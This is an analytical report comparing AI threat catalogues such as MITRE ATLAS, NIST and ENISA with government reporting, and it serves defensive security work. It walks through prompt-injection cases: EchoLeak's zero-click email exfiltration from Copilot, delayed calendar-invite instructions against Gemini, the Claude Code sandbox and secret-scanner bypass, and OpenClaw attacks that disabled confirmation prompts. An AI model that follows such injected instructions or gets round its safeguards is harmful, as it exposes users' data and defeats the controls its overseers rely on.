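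Public catalogues get only part of the knowledge in government threat reports. ENISA and CERT-EU mark their annual reports "TLP:CLEAR", a Traffic Light Protocol label that lets anyone share them. Other labels restrict a document to particular readers, and MITRE could not publish a case study based on a restricted document without permission.

### How an annual landscape differs from a catalogue

ENISA's main threat landscape report covers the year from July to June and follows a published method, according to its *Cyber Threats* page. For the 2025 edition, ENISA analysed nearly 4,900 verified incidents (Paganini, 2025, *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*). For the latest edition, published in September, ENISA (2026) thanks Europol, the communications division of the EU's diplomatic service, and groups through which the car industry, airlines and internet domain registries share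 information about attacks. ENISA used AI to help collect and process the data, and its experts checked the results.

ENISA can estimate which kinds of attack are common because it has records of thousands of incidents, while the 68 case studies in ATLAS are better for finding out how a particular attack worked.

ENISA and ATLAS also publish on different schedules. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, disclosed the LAMEHUG malware in July 2025, just after the period covered by ENISA's 2025 edition. The next edition came out 14 months later, about nine months after ATLAS added a record of LAMEHUG.

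### From an alert to a case study: LAMEHUG

LAMEHUG, the malware that prompted a language model to write its commands, is the clearest example of a government report becoming a catalogue entry.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails that appeared to come from ministry officials |
| 17 July 2025 | It published an alert, number 16039, in Ukrainian |
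| 28 July 2025 | Its parent agency, SSSCIP, posted an English summary |
| 24 December 2025 | MITRE created the ATLAS case study, AML.CS0044 |
| 21 April 2026 | MITRE created an ATT&CK entry for the malware |

The first date comes from The Hacker News (2025) and the second from a malware library's listing of CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

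The alert contained most of what MITRE needed to catalogue the attack. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the attackers controlled the malware through legitimate servers they had broken into. The malware gathered details about the infected computer and searched three common folders for documents. MITRE could match these actions to techniques, which connected them to similar attacks and to mitigations.

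MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *LAMEHUG* (2026), is more detailed. It lists 25 techniques and sub-techniques and names the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which the malware accessed through Hugging Face. It also mentions copies disguised as AI image generators. But ATT&CK classifies the use of the model as two-way communication through a web service, a technique that also covers attacks with no AI. ATLAS has a technique for generating malicious commands, so it is the better place to look for similar malware.

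CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28, the Russian state-backed group, with only moderate confidence. MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK entries both name APT28 but omit that important qualification. There may be a good reason for the omission in ATT&CK. Its entry gives the malware a second name, PROMPTSTEAL, which suggests that another team had analysed it, and cites the source of that name for APT28's involvement too. The ATLAS entry cites only the alert, a news article and a page from the security company Logpoint. A field for confidence in the attribution would solve the problem.

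SSSCIP calls the use of a language model a distinctive feature of LAMEHUG. ATT&CK goes further and describes LAMEHUG as "the first known malware" to build AI directly into an attack in this way. Logpoint's title makes a similar claim. The claim may be true, but it isn't in SSSCIP's summary and doesn't have the authority of a government finding.

LAMEHUG, the only ATLAS case study reported by a government body, is also an attack that uses AI rather than one that targets an AI system.

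### From a review to a standard: the UK assessment

The UK government took a different route, from a review of existing research to a code of practice and then a technical standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the review, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University.

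The researchers conducted two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed papers. Each team checked the other's selection. They considered only English-language sources published on or before 10 February 2024. They also interviewed two experts and five Grant Thornton clients in insurance, banking and the media.

The researchers found 72 AI-related risk assessments and 28 publications from governments or industry bodies. Coverage of the lifecycle was uneven. For example, 22 studies discussed collecting and preparing data, but only seven discussed distributing and maintaining a system. The researchers therefore mapped vulnerabilities across four phases: design, development, deployment and maintenance. They also described how an attacker might exploit each vulnerability and what damage could result.

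They classed a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of AI, and as a software vulnerability if it would still exist without AI. Prompt injection is clearly an AI vulnerability by this definition, but the Postmark attack probably isn't, since a malicious email program could copy messages whether or not an agent was using it.

The review's 23 case studies include theoretical demonstrations as well as real attacks. The researchers acknowledge that a shortage of real cases limited their conclusions. The interviews are also weak evidence about British companies in general, because there were only five clients and some interviewees did not know the AI lifecycle in detail. The clients' organisations either were unaware of their use of AI and its risks, or knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to manage them.

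The government opened a consultation on a draft code of practice on 15 May 2024, the day it published the review. The final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary and has 13 principles, such as tracking assets and securing the supply chain. It keeps the review's four phases and adds a fifth, the end of a system's life. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code.

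Here, information moves mostly from the catalogues to the government. The researchers cite ENISA, NIST and OWASP, and the government then turned that material into advice. A catalogue can describe many attacks on a model without telling a company which precautions it is expected to take. The code sets out those precautions, but its evidence was 14 months old when ETSI published its specification. That delay matters less for general advice, such as keeping track of assets, than it would for a list of current attacks.

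### From a taxonomy to a shared vocabulary: ETSI's ontology

ETSI has also tried to standardise the terms themselves, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025). An ontology here is a set of concepts and the relationships between them. ETSI intends this one to show how AI threats differ from other threats, and it covers AI both as a target and as an attacker's tool.

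A simple taxonomy has one kind of relationship, "is a". In ETSI's older threat tree, for example, forgery is a kind of manipulation, which is a kind of threat. But interception and masquerading are in different branches, and the tree cannot show that an attacker often has to intercept data before impersonating someone. An ontology can include such relationships, which may also differ by direction. In ETSI's example, a pupil should trust a teacher but the teacher need not trust the pupil.

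ETSI defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and the agent's harmful action on the asset. In the Postmark case, the assets were the users' emails, the agent was whoever published the tool and the action was copying the messages. This definition combines the assets that ENISA lists with the attacker behaviour that ATLAS describes. ETSI classes data poisoning as a form of information corruption, though it accepts that poisoning is hard to identify clearly.

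Each statement in the ontology has a subject, a relationship and an object, so a computer can search it. An example might be "poisoned data modifies a model". The ATLAS data file already works a little like this, since it records that a case study "employs" a technique and that one step "leads to" another.

ETSI's vocabulary comes mainly from other standards. The 2025 document extends an earlier ETSI report, GR SAI 001, and takes definitions from ETSI's general method for analysing threats and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms. Its references include the CWE list of software weaknesses and a Microsoft guide to threat modelling, but not ATLAS, ENISA or NIST. The ATLAS case studies do not cite ETSI either. ETSI's vocabulary is precise, but the main catalogues do not appear to share it, so a company that uses both has to translate between them.

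### What agencies report about attacks on AI

Recent agency reports cover attacks that use AI in much more detail than attacks on AI systems. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page lists seven main threats, including ransomware, malware and social engineering, and none is specific to AI systems. The page mentions AI among the trends, as a way to produce disinformation and deepfakes.

The 2025 landscape went somewhat further. Gooding's *ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape*, a summary from the security company Socket, describes AI as both a tool and a target in ENISA's report. Most of the examples involve AI as a tool, such as for phishing, writing malware and running influence operations. The main concern about AI as a target is tampering in the software supply chain.

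In November 2026, ENISA published its biennial report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'ye yönelik siber tehdit seviyesi yüksek kalmaya devam ediyor*, ENISA names ideology as the main cause of incidents and describes AI as a multiplier. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) also emphasises that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. The multiplier effect and the faster exploitation both result from using AI to attack ordinary systems.

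Some government reports do treat AI as a target. In one advisory, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its Australian counterpart have published advice on prompt injection and tampered data, but it covers what could happen and how to prevent it, and does not count attacks.

Agencies may see few attacks on AI because few occur, but the categories they use could also hide some. If an attacker used prompt injection to steal a company's files, the company might report a data theft, and an analyst could reasonably count it under ENISA's "threats against data". The Postmark attack would fit under supply chain attacks. Unless the reporting form includes a question about whether an AI system was involved, even a complete set of mandatory reports would not show how often attackers target AI.

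### How often ATLAS cites governments

The link from governments to ATLAS is weak. The 68 case studies have 122 references between them:

| Type of source | References |
|---|---|
| Companies | 56, including 41 from security vendors |
| News organisations | 13 |
| Research papers | 12 |
| Government bodies | 7 |
| AI Incident Database and AVID | 5 |
| CVE records | 2 |
| Other, such as blogs, talks and code | 27 |

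Four of the seven government references cite entries in the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. These entries describe flaws in products, not attacks by a specific person or group. Two more cite US Justice Department announcements about the man who used wigs to fool ID.me's identity checks. The last cites CERT-UA's alert.

The Justice Department's pages illustrate what a government can add. Researchers could show that wigs and forged licences might fool the system, but a prosecution established who had fooled it this way and how much money he received.

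Governments appear more often as victims than as sources. ATLAS includes incidents involving a tax office in Shanghai, California's unemployment agency and Ukraine's defence sector. MITRE's only reference for the Shanghai case is an article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

These figures cover only the case studies, but MITRE also cites government documents in its advice. For example, its mitigation on AI red teams, added in July 2026, refers to NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. ATLAS also depends on companies because of who contributes to it. The contributors MITRE (2026) names include the banks Standard Chartered and National Australia Bank, and the technology consultancy Sopra Steria. MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to submit case studies, so an agency could now propose one itself.

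Agencies also borrow from the catalogues, most clearly in NIST's taxonomy, which takes several real attacks from ATLAS. ATT&CK has closer ties with governments than ATLAS does. CISA and the FBI used ATT&CK technique numbers in their advisory on the MOVEit break-ins, and advisories tagged this way are easy to add to the catalogue. If agencies tagged attacks on AI with ATLAS numbers, MITRE would have less work and less to interpret. Agencies seem to get more from ATLAS than they give it, but most of the evidence so far concerns NIST.

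### When a report and a catalogue cite each other

Agencies and catalogues borrow from each other, which creates a risk of circular citation. An agency may cite a catalogue as evidence that an attack is real, and the catalogue may then cite the agency. This makes both look better supported without adding any evidence.

The citations for the attack on ProofPoint's email filter are nearly circular. NIST's taxonomy takes the case from ATLAS, and the ATLAS record cites NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The loop is harmless here because MITRE also cites the code and conference talk of the researchers who carried out the attack, so readers can consult those directly.

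The record for Tay, Microsoft's corrupted chatbot, could produce a similar loop. MITRE cites the AI Incident Database and AVID, and AVID's software can import case studies from ATLAS. Someone who found Tay in all three catalogues might mistake the entries for three separate confirmations. The useful source is Microsoft's own account, which MITRE also cites.

A more common problem is that several references go back to one observation. Of the four references in the ATLAS record on stolen access to cloud models, three are posts by Sysdig, the company that discovered the thefts, and the fourth is an entry in the AI Incident Database, which compiles other people's reports. News coverage of LAMEHUG similarly followed CERT-UA's alert. Counting references would make both cases look better confirmed than they are.

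Of the 68 ATLAS case studies, 36 have a single reference and five have none, so most don't even appear to be confirmed by a second source. An agency that cites one of these is usually repeating the account of whoever carried out or discovered the attack. That account may be reliable, but the agency's citation doesn't make it more credible unless its own staff checked the evidence.

Readers can check a record by following its references back to whoever first saw the attack, then looking for anyone who examined it independently. MITRE could help by marking which reference is the original and which repeat it. If MITRE added the US agencies' advisory to the distillation record, for example, readers would need to know whether the agencies had relied on Anthropic's report.

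## One attack in four schemes, and what the catalogues leave out

Two catalogues can describe the same attack very differently even when they rely on the same evidence, because they sort attacks by different things. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good attack for comparing them because it combines several weaknesses. MITRE's summary of the case (AML.CS0059) describes roughly these steps:

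1. The attacker sends the target an email that contains instructions for a language model.
2. Copilot retrieves the email while looking up material for an answer, a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
3. The model follows the instructions. It searches the Microsoft 365 data that the user can access and puts sensitive information into its response.
4. The information leaves in requests to web addresses that the attacker controls. The user does not have to open the email or click a link.

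The attack got past Copilot's three defences against it. Copilot tried to block prompt injections, removed links from answers, and had a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a page can load content.

### The four records side by side

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one catalogue to those of another. The one below covers only EchoLeak. Its ATLAS column matches each step to the technique whose description fits best, and another analyst could divide the attack into different steps.

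| Step | ATLAS | NIST (2025) | OWASP (2026) | ENISA (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Resource control, a capability | No separate entry | No entry |
| The model obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Prompt injection, ranked 1 | No entry |
| Copilot gathers private data | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Privacy, an objective | Sensitive information disclosure, ranked 2 | Data theft |
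| The data leaves | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Privacy, an objective | Improper output handling, ranked 10 | Data theft |

The ATLAS entries are the most useful for deciding where to intervene, because they keep the steps separate. For example, LLM Response Rendering covers answers containing something, such as an image, that the user's program automatically loads from an address carrying the stolen data. A defender who knows this can look for a way to block that request even if the injection succeeds. However, the technique names do not show which defences Copilot already had or why they failed. A reader has to look for the defences in the case summary and for the reasons they failed in the research it cites.

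NIST's categories show how little access the attacker needs, because anyone who can send an email has resource control. But an attack that hides a sentence in a CV would get the same identifier, and the identifier does not show how the data got out. The choice of identifier is also uncertain. Kiribuchi and colleagues' crosswalk matches prompt injection to six NIST identifiers. Two of these, for leaking information from user interactions and for compromising connected resources, could also describe EchoLeak.

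OWASP's list is the easiest for a developer to act on, since each risk is a problem in the application that someone can be asked to fix. But the list does not show that the attacker combined three of these risks, and its ranking could mislead a developer in this case. Improper output handling is last on the list, but the data leaked through it, and a complete fix there would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed the instructions in the email.

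ENISA's 2020 scheme fits EchoLeak worst. Its entry for data theft correctly lists the damage as a loss of confidentiality, but describes an attacker who intercepts data or takes it from storage. A company that responded by encrypting its files would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was supposed to be able to read them.

None of the four schemes records whether the flaw still affects a company's product. A company can look for that in the CVE record, CVE-2025-32711.

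### From the techniques to the defences

The next step is to look up mitigations. Several ATLAS mitigations address EchoLeak's steps, but most of them have limits that the case makes clear:

- Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) include filters that check retrieved documents for malicious instructions. Copilot's defences against prompt injection were of this general kind, and the attack got past them.
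- Permissions for agents that act for one user (AML.M0027) should not exceed the user's own. Copilot could have passed this test, since it searched only data that the user could access.
- Restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the conversation (AML.M0030) could have stopped the search. It would also make an office assistant less useful, because much of what such an assistant reads comes from outsiders.
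- Validating the outputs of an agent's components (AML.M0033) could have stopped the data from leaving. Removing links was an attempt at something similar.
- Logging (AML.M0024) would not have prevented the theft, but it could help a company find out what Copilot had read and sent.

EchoLeak needed text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, and a defender can remove either of the last two without having to recognise a malicious sentence. Microsoft was in a much better position to do this than its customers, but a customer could still reduce the damage by limiting which files each employee, and therefore each employee's Copilot, could open.

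The mapping does not show how well any of these measures work. MITRE's mitigation records describe what to do and sometimes note limits, but they do not give success rates.

### Why a covered technique can still succeed

Security teams often colour in a matrix to show which techniques they have defences for. This is a good way to find techniques nobody has thought about, but a coloured cell is weak evidence that the team would stop or even notice an attack.

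One reason is that a single technique can include many different attacks. The record for LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) lists nine common strategies, including role-play, encoded text and conversations that start harmlessly and escalate. It also includes automated searches for new prompts and direct changes to a model's weights. A team that tested its chatbot only against role-play could mark the technique as covered and still have no defence against the rest.

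A defence may also protect only some of the routes through a system. When Microsoft's researchers attacked Claude Code's GitHub tool, they found that a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access, confined the agent's shell commands but not its file-reading tool, which could reach a secret key. They then had the agent change the key's format so that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets missed it. A company using the tool could truthfully have reported having both a sandbox and a scanner.

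Attackers also adapt to defences. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that contained stolen data, so the Radware researchers who planted false memories in ChatGPT supplied addresses they had prepared in advance. Some agents block their tools during any turn of a conversation that includes untrusted data. MITRE lists a technique for defeating this control, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), in which the malicious text includes an instruction to wait.

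Researchers at the security company SafeBreach demonstrated such a delay against Google's Gemini (AML.CS0063). They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title but followed the instructions only after a later, ordinary reply such as "Thanks". The researchers could then delete calendar events, start a video stream from the user's phone, or control the lights and windows of a connected home.

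Even a good defence can fail against repeated attempts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious emails and an attacker sends ten different ones. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one email gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That chance may be higher if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower if the emails are near-copies of each other.

A cell in the matrix would be more informative if, instead of a colour, it recorded what the team tested, when, and what happened, such as "blocked 46 of 50 injected emails in October". MITRE recommends something close to this in its mitigation on AI red teams (AML.M0035), which says that testers should document unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, test again after a fix, and turn confirmed failures into tests that the team can repeat whenever the system changes.

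### Five attacks that a Japanese guide found missing

A company can only mark techniques that are in the catalogue, so its omissions matter too. In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their own list of attacks with NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. Their list has 11 types of attack, one of which, gathering information about training data, has six variants. They sorted attacks by technical method because they found NIST's classes repetitive. For instance, they argue that NIST's entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks with different goals.

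They found no NIST entry for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning. The first gap is partly a matter of scope, because the 2025 edition of the taxonomy leaves malicious model files to conventional security. They found five attacks missing from ATLAS. None of the five has its own technique in the July 2026 data file either, but some existing records cover part of the ground:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Closest ATLAS record |
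|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out a missing detail about a person in the training data | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001), which includes recovering sensitive features |
| Property inference | Learns something about the training data as a whole | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000), which includes the data's "global characteristics" |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructs a prompt from the output it produced | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056), which covers prompt injection and configuration files but not this method |
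| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove its safeguards or add harmful behaviour | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) and Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), which both mention fine-tuning |
| Rowhammer | Accesses computer memory in a pattern that changes bits stored nearby | None |

ATLAS therefore covers property inference and adversarial fine-tuning, although no technique has either name. The records give only the date of the latest edit, so the relevant wording may be older or newer than the guide. It is less clear whether ATLAS covers attribute inference. The guide matches both attribute inference and model inversion to the same NIST class, reconstruction, which gives some support for grouping them.

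Prompt stealing and Rowhammer are gaps in the catalogues. Rowhammer is the more interesting gap because it works on the hardware. An attacker could change a model's weights in memory without changing the file on disk, so a checksum of the file would not detect the change. ATLAS has a hardware technique, but it covers supply chain tampering. A lack of real incidents would not justify leaving these attacks out, because MITRE could label them Feasible.

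The gaps probably don't matter much to most companies, because an attacker who wants a company's data has easier methods than Rowhammer. The gaps matter more to a cloud provider whose customers share hardware, or to a hospital that publishes a model trained on patients' records.

The comparison can also identify only those attacks that are in the guide but missing from ATLAS, not the reverse. Dozens of ATLAS techniques, such as stealing session cookies, have no counterpart among the guide's 11 types, mainly because Kiribuchi and colleagues deliberately limited the guide to attacks unique to AI.

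### A study that gathered 93 threats

In a larger study from December 2025, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues set out to identify the most common attack methods, the phases and models they affect, and the threats that ATLAS lacks. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They also examined 854 machine-learning code repositories, using GitHub and a database of Python security advisories.

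The researchers built a system of several AI agents, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o, that retrieved passages from more than 300 scientific articles and extracted attack methods, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages. They connected the results in a graph to compare sources and see which threats affect which stages. A separate neural network, designed for graphs, estimated how severe each threat is.

The paper's introduction and abstract differ on which phases are most targeted. The introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection, while the abstract reports that the dominant attack methods disproportionately affect pretraining and inference. The two statements may rest on different counts, because the introduction's also includes vulnerabilities. Inference means using a trained model, which is part of what ATLAS calls Deployment. It appears in both statements, so it is the safest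 of these findings, though it still reflects what researchers and databases describe, since 59% of the threats came from papers.

The most common vulnerabilities in the code repositories were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. These are all conventional software flaws, as we would expect from a search of code repositories.

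### Are the unrecorded threats really unrecorded?

Foundjem and colleagues name three threats in particular that they consider to be beyond what ATLAS covers:

- stealing models through the APIs of commercial language models
- leaks of training data that a model has memorised
- "preference-guided" attacks, in which an attacker asks a model to compare candidate inputs and uses its judgements to improve the next attempt

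The first two were already in ATLAS. MITRE created Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) in 2021, and its description covers copying a model by querying a paid service. LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) dates from October 2023 and includes information from training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues had matched model extraction and data extraction to these two records six months before the December study.

The third claim is more defensible. Foundjem and colleagues warn that larger and better-calibrated models may be more vulnerable to this method because their comparisons guide the attacker better. ATLAS has no technique with that name, but its jailbreak record covers automated searches by attackers who can only query a model, and a preference-guided jailbreak is one such search.

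The disagreement is partly about how detailed a catalogue should be. ATLAS will always be missing many threats if every new algorithm counts as a separate one, but if a technique is a general method, most new papers describe variants of techniques ATLAS already has. A defender usually needs a new record only if a variant calls for a different defence. Preference-guided attacks might meet that test, since a provider could watch for users who repeatedly ask a model to compare similar prompts.

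### How far to trust the December study

Using a language model made it possible to process hundreds of articles, but a model can misread a passage or fill a gap with something plausible. Foundjem and colleagues reduced this risk by making the model work from retrieved evidence. They set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0.4. At that setting, a second run could extract somewhat different threats from the same article.

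The paper also lists convolutional neural networks among the most targeted models and wrongly gives GPT-2 as an example. Convolutional networks pass small filters over their input and are best known for recognising images, whereas GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. GPT-2 may have entered the data through the ATLAS case study on its replication.

The mistake about GPT-2 could be a human one rather than GPT-4o's, because the finding about convolutional networks is older. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Lionel Tidjon and Foutse Khomh, who also worked on the December study. That paper reached the same conclusion from 89 attack scenarios. The two papers overlap in authors and sources, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

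The introduction to ordinary hacking also mistakenly says that attackers install antivirus tools to avoid detection, when they would normally try to disable them. The abstract calls the 26 ATLAS entries real-world incidents, but the July 2026 file, which is larger than the one the researchers had, has only 18 case studies with that label. Unless the researchers split some incidents into several threats, at least eight of the 26 must have been exercises.

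The collection is still a reasonable place to look for attacks that a catalogue has overlooked, because it gives sources for its 93 threats and a reader can check each one. The rankings are much less reliable. Only 38 of the threats came from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, so a handful of misclassified cases could change which model or phase comes first.

### The 500 attacks that ATLAS never held

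Some numbers about ATLAS are wrong by a much wider margin. Krawczyk and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and colleagues about threats to AI-driven systems, report that an analysis of the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" recorded 500 adversarial attacks. Of these, 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment, which would be 268, 176 and 56 attacks.

ATLAS cannot have contained 500 attacks. MITRE numbers its case studies from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, and all 68 numbers are still in use in the July 2026 file. Adding the tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and mitigations brings the total to 299 records, most of which are not attacks.

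The categories are also wrong, because ATLAS has no field that labels an attack as model-level, data-level or deployment-level. Someone else must have assigned those labels. The figures may come from a different dataset that used the ATLAS name, or they may be counts of something smaller than an attack, such as the individual steps in a case study.

Krawczyk and colleagues use the 500 figure to illustrate the scale of attacks on AI, and add that it is only a subset of reported incidents. That makes the error more serious, because a reader would conclude that the true number is well above 500, when ATLAS lists only 18. The figure is best left out wherever it is attributed to ATLAS.

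### Would two analysts choose the same technique?

These comparisons all assume that people who map the same attack will choose the same entry. If they don't, a count of techniques depends partly on who did the mapping.

Both coverage studies compared model extraction and leaks of training data with ATLAS. Kiribuchi and colleagues found matching techniques for both attacks, while Foundjem and colleagues reported both as gaps. The teams may have had slightly different attacks in mind, and two examples are too few to estimate a rate of agreement. But these were specialists with time to read the descriptions, and an analyst in the middle of an incident would have less time.

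Some of the disagreement comes from overlapping records. For energy-latency attacks, Kiribuchi and colleagues chose Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) and Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). Another analyst could just as well choose Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), which also covers inputs that require heavy computation. The best choice depends on whether the attacker wanted to run up a bill or shut down the service, which may not be clear from the inputs alone.

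EchoLeak has similar ambiguities. The malicious email could count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application or as RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). The injection could be Indirect or Triggered (AML.T0051.002), a sub-technique for instructions that a user's action sets off. Two analysts who chose differently in both cases would record the same parent technique for the injection but different techniques for the email.

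A proper test would give several analysts the same incident reports and compare their choices. The simple percentage of agreement is a poor measure, because most techniques are absent from most attacks and two people can agree on that by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two analysts read the same 100 reports and each finds prompt injection in ten, with only five reports in common. They give the same answer for 90 reports, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.1² + 0.9²), so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The analysts agree on 90% of the reports but are not very consistent at recognising prompt injection.

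The same test would work for language models, but high agreement between two runs of the same model would not show that the mapping is correct, because both runs may make the same mistake. Researchers would also need to compare the model's choices with those of people who had read the reports carefully.

Clearer boundaries between techniques would probably help both people and models. MITRE has started adding them to some records. In the entry for AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), for example, it explains that malicious content from an attacker's own website may instead be Drive-by Compromise, and that a tool that deliberately alters its own results belongs under AI Agent Tool Poisoning. MITRE could add a similar note on when an email counts as RAG Poisoning.

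## Keeping the catalogues current

Drawing clearer boundaries between techniques would mean editing old records, and MITRE is still catching up on new ones. ATLAS has grown quickly since the autumn of 2025, but most of the case studies added since then describe attacks that were at least six months old when MITRE added them.

### How quickly ATLAS has grown

The ATLAS catalogue grew slowly for four years after MITRE (2021) launched its website, and then very quickly. The November 2025 figures below come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. The other figures come from MITRE's release notes and data file.

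| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 68 |

ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the next ten months. Much of the recent growth covers attacks on agents, including nearly all of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques added in the September 2025 release. Growth in techniques may now have paused. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, an automated capture of the data, already listed 101 in May 2026.

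Releases used to be irregular. MITRE's list of updates has 18 entries from June 2021 to October 2025, or about one every three months, but there were none between March and October 2024. Three attacks that became public during that gap had no ATLAS record until 2025: LLMjacking, the false bank details that Zenity fed to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a prompt injection that stole private data through Slack AI, an assistant in an office messaging service.

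### How long an attack takes to get a record

Each case study in the July 2026 file has a date for the attack and a date on which MITRE created the record. These are the delays for ten of them:

| Case study | Attack | Record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathGPT, a maths chatbot that ran an attacker's code | 28 January 2023 | 1 March 2023 | 32 days |
| Theft of conversations from Google Bard | 23 November 2023 | 22 April 2025 | 17 months |
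| LLMjacking | 6 May 2024 | 22 April 2025 | 12 months |
| Theft of data through Slack AI | 20 August 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 15 months |
| Deletion of files by Claude's computer-use agent | 24 October 2024 | 30 January 2026 | 15 months |
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Amazon Q | 13 July 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 7 months |
| Postmark tool | September 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
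| Remote control of OpenClaw | 3 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 3 days |
| Claude Code's GitHub tool | 5 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 56 days |

The median delay is about nine months. These ten are not a random sample, but at least 22 of the 36 case studies MITRE has created since late September 2025 describe attacks that were already six or more months old.

Delays look much shorter for the newest attacks. MITRE recorded seven of the eight 2026 attacks in the July file within two months. But this comparison leaves out the slow cases, because a file from July 2026 cannot contain a 2026 attack that takes a year to record. MITRE is also still working through a backlog. Eight of the 11 case studies it created in June and July 2026 are about attacks from 2024 or 2025.

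Some of the dates are unreliable. The record for PyTorch, a machine-learning library that attackers compromised in December 2022, has a creation date of 3 February 2022, ten months before the attack. Two other case studies have the same creation date, although MITRE announced both as new in October 2021. Someone probably filled in the date for all three at once. The recorded attack dates can also be too late. The Claude Code case uses the date Microsoft published its research, a month after Anthropic fixed the problem. The true delays are somewhat longer than those in the table.

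How much this matters depends on what a reader wants. A Microsoft customer could find out about EchoLeak without ATLAS because the flaw had a CVE number. A missing technique is a bigger problem because analysts have no exact name for what they are seeing. The technique that best fits Copilot's search for private data, Data from AI Services: RAG Databases, entered ATLAS in September 2025, four months after EchoLeak. Techniques can also be added well before the case studies that illustrate them. MITRE added the technique for stealing data through an agent's tools in the same month as the Postmark attack, but took another six months to write up the attack.

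### Intervals at NIST, ENISA and ATT&CK

NIST published its last two final editions 14 months apart. The draft of the next edition came out 20 months after that, and Vassilev and colleagues are accepting comments on it, so the final version will take longer. ENISA updates its general threat landscape every year but has not revised its AI landscape since 2020.

ATT&CK has the most regular schedule. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release every April and October since at least 2023. Between these, MITRE issues smaller releases that correct errors but do not usually add content.

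A long interval between updates harms a taxonomy less than a knowledge base, because most new attacks fit an existing class. It becomes a problem when a new kind of system appears. In the autumn of 2026, NIST's final edition had very little on agents, although MITRE had been adding agent techniques for a year.

### OpenClaw: a test of rapid response

In early 2026, MITRE tried a much faster approach with OpenClaw. This open-source assistant, originally called ClawdBot, runs on its owner's computer and answers through ordinary messaging apps. It can run commands and use the owner's accounts. Security researchers published four attacks on it within ten days:

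- On 25 January, Jamieson O'Reilly reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that were open to the internet, some without a login. They exposed keys to services such as Slack and Telegram. O'Reilly could also get OpenClaw to run commands by typing requests into its chat window.
- On 26 January, O'Reilly reported publishing a poisoned "skill", or add-on, in a public registry. It made OpenClaw contact O'Reilly's server. O'Reilly used this access only to warn the people who had installed the skill.
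- On 1 February, the company DepthFirst showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control. The attack stole a login token, turned off the setting that asks users to confirm actions, and ran commands outside the container meant to isolate the agent.
- On 3 February, HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw run a script. The script then added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands.

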